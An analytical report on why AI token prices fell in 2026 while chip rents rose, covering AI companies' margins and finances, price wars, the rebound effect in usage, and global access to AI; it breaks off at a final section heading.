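Shortages of chips, memory and grid connections made computing more expensive in 2026, yet customers paid less and less per token. These low prices can last if the cost of producing each token has fallen too, but if AI companies are selling below cost, prices will stay low only while investors are willing to cover the losses.

### Token prices fell while chip rents rose

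Two indexes track what customers pay on average. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, bases its index on what US businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. Silicon Data's index, which weights each model's price by how much customers use it, peaked at $2.07 in late May.

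By 22 October Silicon Data's index had dropped 54% from its peak, to about $0.95, as Phillips reported. Ramp's was 48% below a late-February peak of $1.22, which puts it at about $0.63. (The two accounts give different peaks for Ramp's index, perhaps because Ramp revises its estimates as more transactions come in.)

Silicon Data's short-term rental price for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 28% between May and November because demand had outrun supply. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) concluded that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing.

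That conclusion depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour, which neither index includes. Rent is at 128% of its May level and the token price is at 46%, so a provider that rents at short notice needs about 2.8 times as many tokens per chip-hour as in May to keep the same margin. A provider with a long contract at a fixed rent needs about 2.2 times as many.

### Why an average price falls

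The average price paid per token falls when AI companies cut their list prices, but also when customers switch to cheaper models. *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, a Ramp article reprinted by the radio station 97.1 The River, reports that $1,000 could buy a business 704 million tokens from GPT-5.5 or 14,567 million from the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Those amounts equate to $1.42 and $0.07 per million tokens. A business that divides its tokens equally between the two models pays an average of $0.74 per million. If it cuts GPT-5.5's share to a quarter, its average falls 45%, to $0.41, even though neither model's price has changed.

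Frontier models' share of Ramp customers' tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, and some businesses told Ramp they now steer staff towards cheaper models by default. But this shift is too small to explain the whole fall in the average price, because it would have lowered the average by only 15% even if all the other models had been free. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's average price fell 38%, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

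The growing use of agents also lowers the average price, because many of their tokens are cached and therefore cheap. Small models and cached tokens cost less to serve, so this part of the fall in price need not reduce margins.

Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to its stock-market listing documents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is 3.4% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. If the reductions applied for only half the quarter, their full effect would be about 7%, well below the 22% fall in Anthropic's average price in Ramp's data. Unless Ramp's customers are unusual, most of that fall came from the use of cheaper models and caching.

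### More tokens from each chip

Better software and newer chips can lower the cost of a token even while rents rise, but a 2.8-fold gain in five months would be very fast for one model on unchanged chips. That gain is much easier to reach when customers are also moving to smaller models, which produce more tokens an hour on the same hardware.

OpenAI has given unusually specific figures for its own savings. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, and helped to cut serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, they reduce the cost of a token by about 30%.

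### The price war

OpenAI said it was passing its savings on when it cut prices in July, but the cuts varied widely. These are its prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input, before and after | Output, before and after | Date of cut (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00 to $0.20 | $6.00 to $1.20 | 30 July |
| Terra | $2.50 to $2.00 | $15.00 to $12.00 | 30 July |
| Sol | $5.00 to $4.00 | $30.00 to $20.00 | 21 August |

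Terra's 20% price cut is smaller than the estimated saving, so the saving alone could cover it. If Luna's serving cost also fell by 30%, its price after the 80% cut covers that cost only if the old price was at least 3.5 times the old cost, a gross margin of 71% or more. Either Luna had a very large margin at launch, or it benefited from savings that OpenAI didn't quantify, or OpenAI now sells it at a loss.

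The timing suggests that competition prompted the price cuts. OpenAI cut Luna's price only three weeks after launching it, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were pressuring both it and Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later pointed out that Luna was cheaper than some of those models. Sol's price cut was explicitly promotional and guaranteed only until 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). A company whose costs had permanently fallen would have less reason to call a lower price temporary.

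Few American businesses have switched to open-weight models. Only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI on Ramp's platform use them, and Ramp thinks the true share is lower. The possibility of switching may still hold prices down, and OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other. Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI all year, which suggests customers will pay extra for its models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks this advantage is shrinking.

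### The cost of one more request

Whether a price covers costs depends on which costs are included. Serving one more request on an otherwise idle chip costs little more than the electricity, so selling at almost any price is better than leaving the chip idle.

Over a year, customers' payments also have to cover the chips, the buildings and the capacity that is idle outside busy hours. Gross margin is revenue minus these costs of serving customers. Full cost also includes research, salaries, marketing and the training of new models, so a company can make money on every answer and still lose billions overall.

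AI companies reserve computing years ahead and owe the money whether or not they use it. When demand is lower than expected, each company gains by selling its spare capacity at a low price, even if prices across the industry no longer cover the full cost. This helps explain why price wars can push prices so low. The servers left unsold in late November make further cuts of this kind more likely.

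### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic spent far more than it earned in 2025, but it has come close to breaking even in 2026. The table shows operating results, which include the costs of research, training and pay but exclude changes in the value of the company's debt. Anthropic's figures come from its listing documents, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and, for 2025, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala). OpenAI's come from leaked accounts described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

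| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −160% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Over −$8 billion | Over −170% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −35% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

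Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and they became more valuable as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. By that measure, it had so far spent only about $10 billion more than its customers had paid it.

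The best evidence on the cost of serving customers comes from the second quarter, when Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48% of its revenue (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Even if all of that computing had gone into answering requests, 52% of revenue would have been left. Some of it went into training, so the margin over the computing cost of serving customers was higher. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated the gross margin at about 44%. Both figures could be right if other costs of sale, such as the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Anthropic's models, took up at least 8% of revenue.

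Two expenses explain Anthropic's third-quarter loss. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than computing on its multi-year contracts. In the wider market, contracts of three to six months have recently cost about twice as much as three-year ones. If Anthropic paid a similar premium, long contracts would have saved it about $2.5 billion in the quarter.

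The shortage of chips therefore reduced Anthropic's profit instead of raising its prices, at least for now. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donations and employees' shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because its figures are a year older and predate the price war. In 2025 it spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, much like Anthropic that year. The two companies' revenues are also not directly comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys a dollar of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents.

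Yearly accounts can also make a growing company's prices look further below cost than they are. Part of what the company spends on training in 2026 goes towards models that will earn money in 2027, when it expects more customers. But training is closer to a running cost than to a one-time investment, because rivals match a new model's abilities within months, the model's price then drops, and a company that stops training falls behind.

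### Prices without a training bill

The prices charged by independent companies that run open-weight models are a useful guide to what running a model costs. These companies download a finished model for free, so they have no training costs to recover, and most have no monopoly that would let them charge a high margin. If such a company keeps its price low for years, that price must roughly cover its chips, electricity and staff.

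Open-weight model prices suggest that most of the fall in AI prices before 2026 reflected lower costs rather than companies selling at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, prices fell almost as fast among the best-value open-weight models as among all best-value models. If losses at OpenAI and similar companies had caused most of the fall, open-weight prices should have fallen much less.

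Estimates of running costs also show that Luna's price could be profitable. Luna's output price of $1.20 per million tokens lies between SemiAnalysis' cost estimates for Qwen3.5 ($0.12) and the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro ($1.41). OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size, but it would have a large margin if Luna cost about as much to run as Qwen3.5, and would lose money on Luna's output if it cost as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

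This check is limited because independent providers also raise money from investors and may sell at a loss to gain customers. Prices set by the models' own developers are weaker evidence, especially in China, where Roytburg reports that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others are in their own price war. Independent providers also depend on someone else to pay for the next model, so their prices show that today's abilities can stay cheap but give little indication of who will pay to develop better ones.

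### Payments that depend on growth

Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of that by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the level of the third quarter of 2026 would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year.

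Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of its $630 billion in main infrastructure deals, but Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has time to adjust because its cash, short-term investments and credit line came to $146.6 billion in September, about twice the payments due in the following year.

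The companies that build the data centres are also spending ahead of their income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported that by October, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in.

A company can have negative cash flow even when all its data centres are profitable. Suppose each gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and then earns $10 billion a year, net of running costs, enough to pay for itself in about four years. A company that builds one site in the first year, two in the second and four in the third has cash flows of −$38 billion, −$66 billion and −$122 billion. It needs more outside money each year until it slows its building. If demand then falls short, the newest sites will have had the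 least time to recover their costs.

Optimists reply that revenue will catch up. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that Anthropic can easily meet its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is near saturation. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. *Jevons or Bust*, by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, similarly argues that the size of the construction boom hardly matters as long as use of AI keeps growing.

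But growing use pays for data centres only if customers spend more. In Ramp's data, businesses used more tokens in August and September, but their spending on tokens stayed flat. Spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, though Ramp notes that summer holidays may explain some of the drop. Anthropic's total revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before.

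### If investors withdrew

An AI company that lost its investors could raise prices, but competition would limit the increase. If OpenAI tripled Luna's price, customers could move to an open-weight model of similar quality. The best models have fewer substitutes, so their prices could rise more. The company could also save money by training fewer new models. The abilities people already use would then stay cheap, but new ones would arrive more slowly.

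Bankruptcies could make computing cheaper for a while. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they had planned. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and much of the cable lay unused as "dark fibre". Investors lost their money, but new owners who bought the cables cheaply could sell capacity at prices too low to cover the cost of the original construction.

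Something similar could happen to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds behind such projects vulnerable if token prices fall too far. If a buyer got a nearly new gigawatt site for a quarter of its $38 billion construction cost, the site's yearly cost in Epoch AI's model would fall from $8.5 billion to about $2.8 billion. The buyer could then profitably rent out the chips for a third of the original yearly cost.

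The bargain would not last as long as it did with fibre. Cables can carry traffic for decades, and their owners can increase capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips make up most of the value of an AI data centre. If they kept improving at the recent pace, new chips would do the same work so much more cheaply after three years that the buyer's discount on the old ones would be worth little. The buildings and grid connections would stay useful for much longer, but someone would have to pay for new chips.

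## Why AI bills can rise while token prices fall

Token prices roughly halved between the spring and autumn of 2026, yet some large companies spent those months trying to control their AI bills. The token price is only one of three numbers that make up a bill:

bill = token price × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose a sales manager asks a chatbot why orders fell last month. The chatbot writes a 1,000-token answer, which costs one cent at $10 per million tokens. A year later the price has fallen to $1 per million, and she asks an agent the same question. The agent writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then makes ten tool calls of 1,000 tokens each to search the order records and run calculations. It checks the result, finds a mistake and repeats the reasoning and tool calls. Finally it writes a 2,000-token report. The agent has written 30,000 tokens in total, which cost three cents, three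 times as much as the chatbot's answer.

The agent wrote 30,000 tokens, which cost three cents, so the bill tripled even though the token price fell tenfold. That excludes input tokens, which would add more to the agent's bill than to the chatbot's. If the manager likes the reports and asks five times as many questions, her monthly bill will be 15 times what it was.

The extra questions are a good sign, since she presumably finds the answers worth more than three cents. The extra tokens per question are worth paying for only if the report is better than the chatbot's answer. A company that sees only its total bill can't tell whether it rose because people asked more questions or because each question used more tokens.

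### How many tokens a task takes

Gartner estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens a model generates per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, or roughly fivefold a year. Models also grew about 4,000-fold in size over that time, so each token took more computing. But the tasks became longer too. In 2019 GPT-2 could do programming jobs that take a person a few seconds, while the best models of 2025 could do some that take hours.

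The number of tokens needed for the same task can fall. GPT-5.2 used about an eighth as many output tokens as o4-mini to get the same score on FrontierMath, and Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between two versions of its Sonnet model. Some agent tasks are already very cheap. Tencent says its Hy4 Flash model can complete an automated task for 0.038 yuan, about half a US cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Tencent chose the task, so it is probably easy.

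### The rising cost of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time on each of three benchmarks. That cost rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Both can happen because the last few points on a test are the most expensive to gain.

They also estimated how much of the progress in scores came from spending more, by comparing how fast the scores of the best-value models rose with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. With the cost fixed, scores rose about half as fast on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but only 15% to 19% more slowly on the mathematics and software engineering benchmarks. In mathematics, models that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as models that cost $1.00 had done three months earlier.

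The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because the data include only seven models that set a record on GPQA-Diamond and five that did so on each of the other two benchmarks. The cost of running even a single model can be uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. But the benchmark's organisers had since raised their estimate for a lower setting from $20 to $200, and Ord (2025) inferred that the highest setting actually cost nearer $30,000.

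### Ord's hourly rate and Denain's reply

If an agent's tasks cost three times as much but would also take a person three times as long, the agent is as good a bargain as before. Ord therefore looks at cost per hour of human work. He uses data from METR, a group that measures the length of programming tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person.

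METR published a chart of how the length of task a model can complete grows as more money is spent on each task. Ord found each model's lowest hourly rate on the chart and compared it with a human software engineer at $120 an hour. The lowest rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Rates were far higher near the limit of a model's ability. By his reading, GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. For o3 the rate reached $350 an hour, and it would still fail half the time, so a customer would need two attempts on average for each success, plus some way of telling which attempt had worked.

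Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it seems weaker than that. METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the expensive o1, and these models produce most of the upward trend. Ord's method also inflates the hourly rate. The chart shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and many tasks finish well below that limit. The limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model completes, but Ord divides it by the length of a more typical task.

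In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to take orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain objected that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out. The comparison therefore can't show how cheap the same ability becomes later. Denain estimates that its cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the human engineer's $120 in six to eight months.

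Ord and Denain could both be right. How long a customer must wait to afford a new model depends on how fast the cost of running the best model rises and how fast the cost of a given ability falls. Suppose the best model gets three times as expensive to run each year, and any given ability gets ten times cheaper each year after it first appears. A customer who can just afford today's best model will be able to afford next year's about six months after its release, and the following year's nearly a year after its release. If the best model instead gets 18 times as expensive each year, those waits are about 15 and 30 months. In both cases the customer's AI keeps improving but falls further behind the best.

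### Jevons and coal

The number of tasks, the third number in the bill, usually grows when tasks get cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use had soared after James Watt's steam engine cut the amount of coal needed for each job (Fortune, 2026). Cheaper steam power made it worth installing engines where they had once cost too much to run. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the original saving.

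Token use can soar without any Jevons paradox, though people often cite its rise as proof that the paradox applies to AI. Phillips, for instance, writes that Jevons was right about usage but that investors care about dollars. Jevons was writing about coal, which engines consumed to do work. Tokens are closer to the work, and the equivalent of coal is the computing or the money that goes into producing them.

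Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. For large changes it is safer to use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use ÷ old use) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

Spending is price times use, so if the price halves, use has to more than double before spending rises. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves spending unchanged, and a higher one increases it. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, uses the example of bread. If the price halves and a family buys twice as many loaves, its bill stays the same. If it buys only 25% more, its bill falls by over a third, and the elasticity is about 0.3. (Tunguz gives 0.5 because he divides the two percentages, a shortcut that works only for small changes.)

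### What happened to spending in 2026

AI spending doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to an index from Silicon Data. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action", Fortune reported.

By autumn the effect was much weaker. Between October and November, paid token use rose 79%, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). These figures are consistent, since 1.79 × 0.61 is 1.09, and imply an elasticity of about 1.2. With the price down 39%, use had to grow by 64% to keep spending level.

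The article doesn't name the index behind these figures, but it is very probably OpenRouter, a service that lets developers buy access to many companies' models with one account. EconoTimes described a later article, which names OpenRouter, as extending the same reporting. The two models singled out in the first article were also the two most used on OpenRouter in late November, and OpenRouter's own elasticity for the fourth quarter is also 1.2. The first article came out on 26 November, so its figures can't cover the whole month.

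| Data | Token use | Spending | Average price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | −83% | 2.2 |
| Probably OpenRouter, October to November | +79% | +8% | −39% | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, four weeks compared with the previous four | +39% | About 0% | −28% | 1.0 |
| Businesses on Ramp, as given by Tunguz | 11.1-fold | 4.7-fold | −58% | 2.8 |

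(The elasticities follow from the changes in use and spending, as do the prices in the last two rows. Tunguz himself gives 4.3 for Ramp, apparently because he used a price fall of 43%, which doesn't match his other two figures.)

OpenRouter's quarterly elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes the decline as a sign that cheaper tokens no longer pay for themselves, but warns that OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. Its figures exclude subscriptions, free models and tokens that customers buy directly from developers such as OpenAI.

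These numbers are not strict elasticities, because they don't isolate the effect of price. Suppose use grows 30% because more programmers discover coding agents, and the average price falls 5% in the same month. The formula gives about 5, although the lower price caused none of the growth. The second quarter's 5.5 may have arisen in much the same way. Tunguz's best evidence for a strong rebound has the same weakness. Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132% after its Opus 4.5 model cut the cost of a task, but the new model may also have attracted customers by being better.

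Most of the 39% fall in the average price probably came from customers moving to cheaper models, unless a few very popular models had large price cuts. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day that month. Of these prices, 83% never changed, and there were 129 cuts and 123 increases.

Use did shift towards smaller, cheaper models. 宋 (2026) calculated in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* that one model from DeepSeek's small Flash line accounted for 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in the last full week of November. Tencent's Hy4 Flash came second with 26.6 trillion. It costs 0.5 yuan (about seven US cents) per million input tokens and uses only 12 billion parameters for each token. Its tokens therefore require far less computing than a frontier model's, so demand for chips has grown less than token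 use.

A temporary discount comes closer to isolating the effect of price. OpenAI discounted its Terra and Luna models for about three weeks in July and August, and daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. But most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. One seller's price cut can therefore greatly increase its own sales while adding much less to total sales.

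A similar pattern may hold at larger scale. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that prices have fallen almost as fast, so cheaper tokens don't increase AI companies' revenue by themselves. Overall, the extra use caused by lower prices in 2026 was large enough to offset the fall in prices, but by November it was adding little or nothing to spending.

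### From heavy use to spending limits

Companies' own policies help to explain the slowdown. In the spring many encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a habit that became known as "tokenmaxxing", and some displayed each employee's use on a leaderboard. Nvidia stood to gain more than almost anyone from heavy token use, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, as Roytburg reported.

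A leaderboard rewards using more tokens per task, whether or not the extra tokens are useful. Amazon and Meta dropped theirs in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Cheaper LLM tokens led to bigger AI bills (Jevons paradox)*, an online article that is a weak source for the details, reports that Uber used up its yearly AI budget in four months and, from June, limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool.

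By September some companies had made a cheaper model the default. Ramp's economist Kharazian told Roytburg that businesses were increasingly choosing mid-priced models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. The 1% of firms that use AI most were spending about $7,200 per employee a month, around a third of Huang's target. Kharazian told Phillips in November that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest, because "you can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done".

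Budget limits affect the elasticity figures. If a company spends $100,000 a month on AI whatever the price, halving the price doubles its use, and the measured elasticity is 1. The drop towards 1 in late 2026 would be expected if many customers had started to work within fixed budgets, so it doesn't necessarily mean they had run out of uses for AI.

Large companies tend to keep the savings from cheaper tokens, while growing companies whose main product is built on AI use more tokens, according to a summary of OpenRouter's findings in 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026). For a start-up that sells an AI coding tool, cheaper tokens lower the cost of its product and can bring in new customers. An insurance company that uses AI to sort claims has a limited number of claims, so it has less reason to use more tokens when they get cheaper.

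Sellers may also change what they charge for. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. The customer would then know in advance what a task would cost, and OpenAI would bear the cost when its model reasoned for too long or had to start again.

### Who pays less and who pays more

Consider three companies that each spent $1,000 a month on AI a year ago. The first is happy with last year's quality and has the same amount of work. If prices at fixed performance have kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, it can now pay $100 to $200 a month by switching models. Zhu found that the price of an unchanged model falls by only about 10% a year, so a company that keeps the same model saves much less.

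The second company also keeps last year's quality but uses AI for more work. It controls its bill because it can stop adding tasks when the next one isn't worth the money. At a fifth of the old price, it could do five times as much work without paying more than before.

The third always wants the best answer available. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured, its bill would be $3,000 to $18,000. Few companies need the best model for every task, and one that used it only for the hardest tenth would pay much less. If that tenth used to cost $100 and now costs $300 to $1,800, while the other $900 of work now costs $90 to $180, the total is $390 to $1,980. Even a company that chooses its models carefully could therefore pay more than before because of a small share of its work.

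## Whether cheaper AI reaches more people and firms

AI of last year's quality now costs a fraction of last year's price, but that has not necessarily brought in many new users. "Spread widely" can mean that most people use AI at all, that most people can afford the best models, or that most firms have built AI into their work. None of these was true worldwide by late 2026, and price is only part of the reason.

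### People who use AI at all

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimate of AI use, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). The company adjusts anonymised data from its own software for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. The worldwide share rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

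AI use is much higher in rich countries. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts adoption among working-age people at 28.8% in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap is widening. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate at 73.3%, up from the 64.0% that Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reported for the end of 2025. Thailand's rate is 13.4%.

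These are rough estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Many people in poor countries own only a phone and rarely use Microsoft's software, so the estimates for those countries depend heavily on the adjustments. The estimates also count someone who tried a chatbot once in three months the same as someone who uses one all day.

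Anthropic's data on its own chatbot, Claude, show a similar divide. In Anthropic's September 2025 comparison, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Anthropic also found that, across countries, 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person.

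Anthropic (2026) repeated in January that a country's income explains its AI adoption well. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used the same data to show that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Even where it does hold, the cost of AI may not be the reason, because richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs.

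Comparing rich countries with each other is a better test of whether price limits AI use. Nearly half of working-age people in France, Norway and Ireland use AI, compared with only 33.0% in the United States, where the average income is well above France's. Free chatbots are available in all four countries, so price can hardly be why two-thirds of working-age Americans don't use AI.

### A $20 subscription and the average income

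No survey counts the people who can afford the best AI models, but prices and incomes allow a rough estimate. AI companies commonly charge about $20 a month for a standard subscription and up to $200 for heavy use of their best models. The UN's Broadband Commission set a target that entry-level broadband in low- and middle-income countries should cost less than 2% of monthly national income per person by 2025. By the same standard, a $20 AI subscription would be affordable where national income per person is above $12,000 a year.

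The table uses rounded figures for national income per person in 2024. The $4.50 price is roughly what OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Go, a plan with lower limits than the $20 one, when it launched the plan in India in August 2025.

| Country | Average monthly income | $4.50 plan | $20 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Brazil | $830 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 24% |
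| India | $225 | 2.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| Uganda | $83 | 5.4% | 24% | 240% |

By this yardstick, the $200 plan is too expensive even for the average American, and the $20 plan is slightly too expensive for the average Brazilian. The Indian price is almost exactly at the limit. Most people have less than the average income, because a minority earn far more and national income includes company profits. They also have to pay for an internet connection, which already costs more than 2% of income in many poor countries.

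OpenAI launched its $20 subscription in February 2023, and for years afterwards it improved the models in the plan instead of cutting the price. Subscribers in rich countries got more for their money, while people who could not afford $20 had to wait for a cheaper plan or a better free one. If the price of a given quality keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year and subscription prices start to follow, today's $20 service would cost $4.50 within 8 to 11 months and reach Uganda's limit, about $1.70, in 13 to 19 months.

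### Who pays for free chatbots

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. Suppose someone sends ten requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, which is about the average in the usage data Epoch AI cites. At the price OpenAI set in July for Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, a month of this would cost about 65 cents. Shorter chats or a smaller model could cost a provider much less.

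Advertising could cover a bill of that size, but more easily in some regions than in others. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the US and Canada but only about $5.50 in the Asia-Pacific region, or $1.80 a month. A chatbot that earned half as much per user there would still cover 65 cents a month, but not the cost of an agent that uses $2 on each job. OpenAI began testing adverts in the US in early 2026, on its free plan and on ChatGPT Go.

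Companies also give subscriptions away to win customers early. From November 2025, OpenAI offered new users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go. Such offers can end once a company has the users it wants, so they are weaker evidence of lasting access than a free service that covers its costs.

Free access seems to draw in people in poorer countries. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT use was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, though from a much smaller base. So price is already a minor obstacle to ordinary chat. It is a bigger obstacle to using the best models and running long agent tasks, because no advertiser will pay for those.

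### Electricity, phones and language

Even free AI services are no use to people without an internet connection. About a quarter of the world's people were offline in 2025, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the main constraints, and lower token prices don't remove any of them.

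Devices became a bigger obstacle in 2026, because the memory shortage that raised the price of AI servers also made phones and computers more expensive. Cheap phones are affected most, since memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Suppose a $100 phone contains $15 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If memory triples in price and makers pass on only the extra cost, the price of the cheap phone rises by 30% and that of the expensive one by 12%.

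The cheap phone would then cost a Ugandan on the average income more than a month and a half's income, instead of a little over a month's. Spread over three years of use, the extra $30 comes to 83 cents a month, more than the 65 cents it would cost to serve that person's chats. The AI boom may therefore have added more to the cost of getting online than cheaper tokens saved.

A user's language affects both the quality and the price of AI services. Models learn from far more English than Amharic or Burmese, so their answers in those languages tend to be worse. Software also splits text in those languages into more tokens, so the same sentence can cost several times as much to process. People who can't read easily need a model that understands speech, ideally in their own dialect. Developers have to make these improvements language by language, and they have less reason to do so where customers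 have little money.

### Firms that use AI

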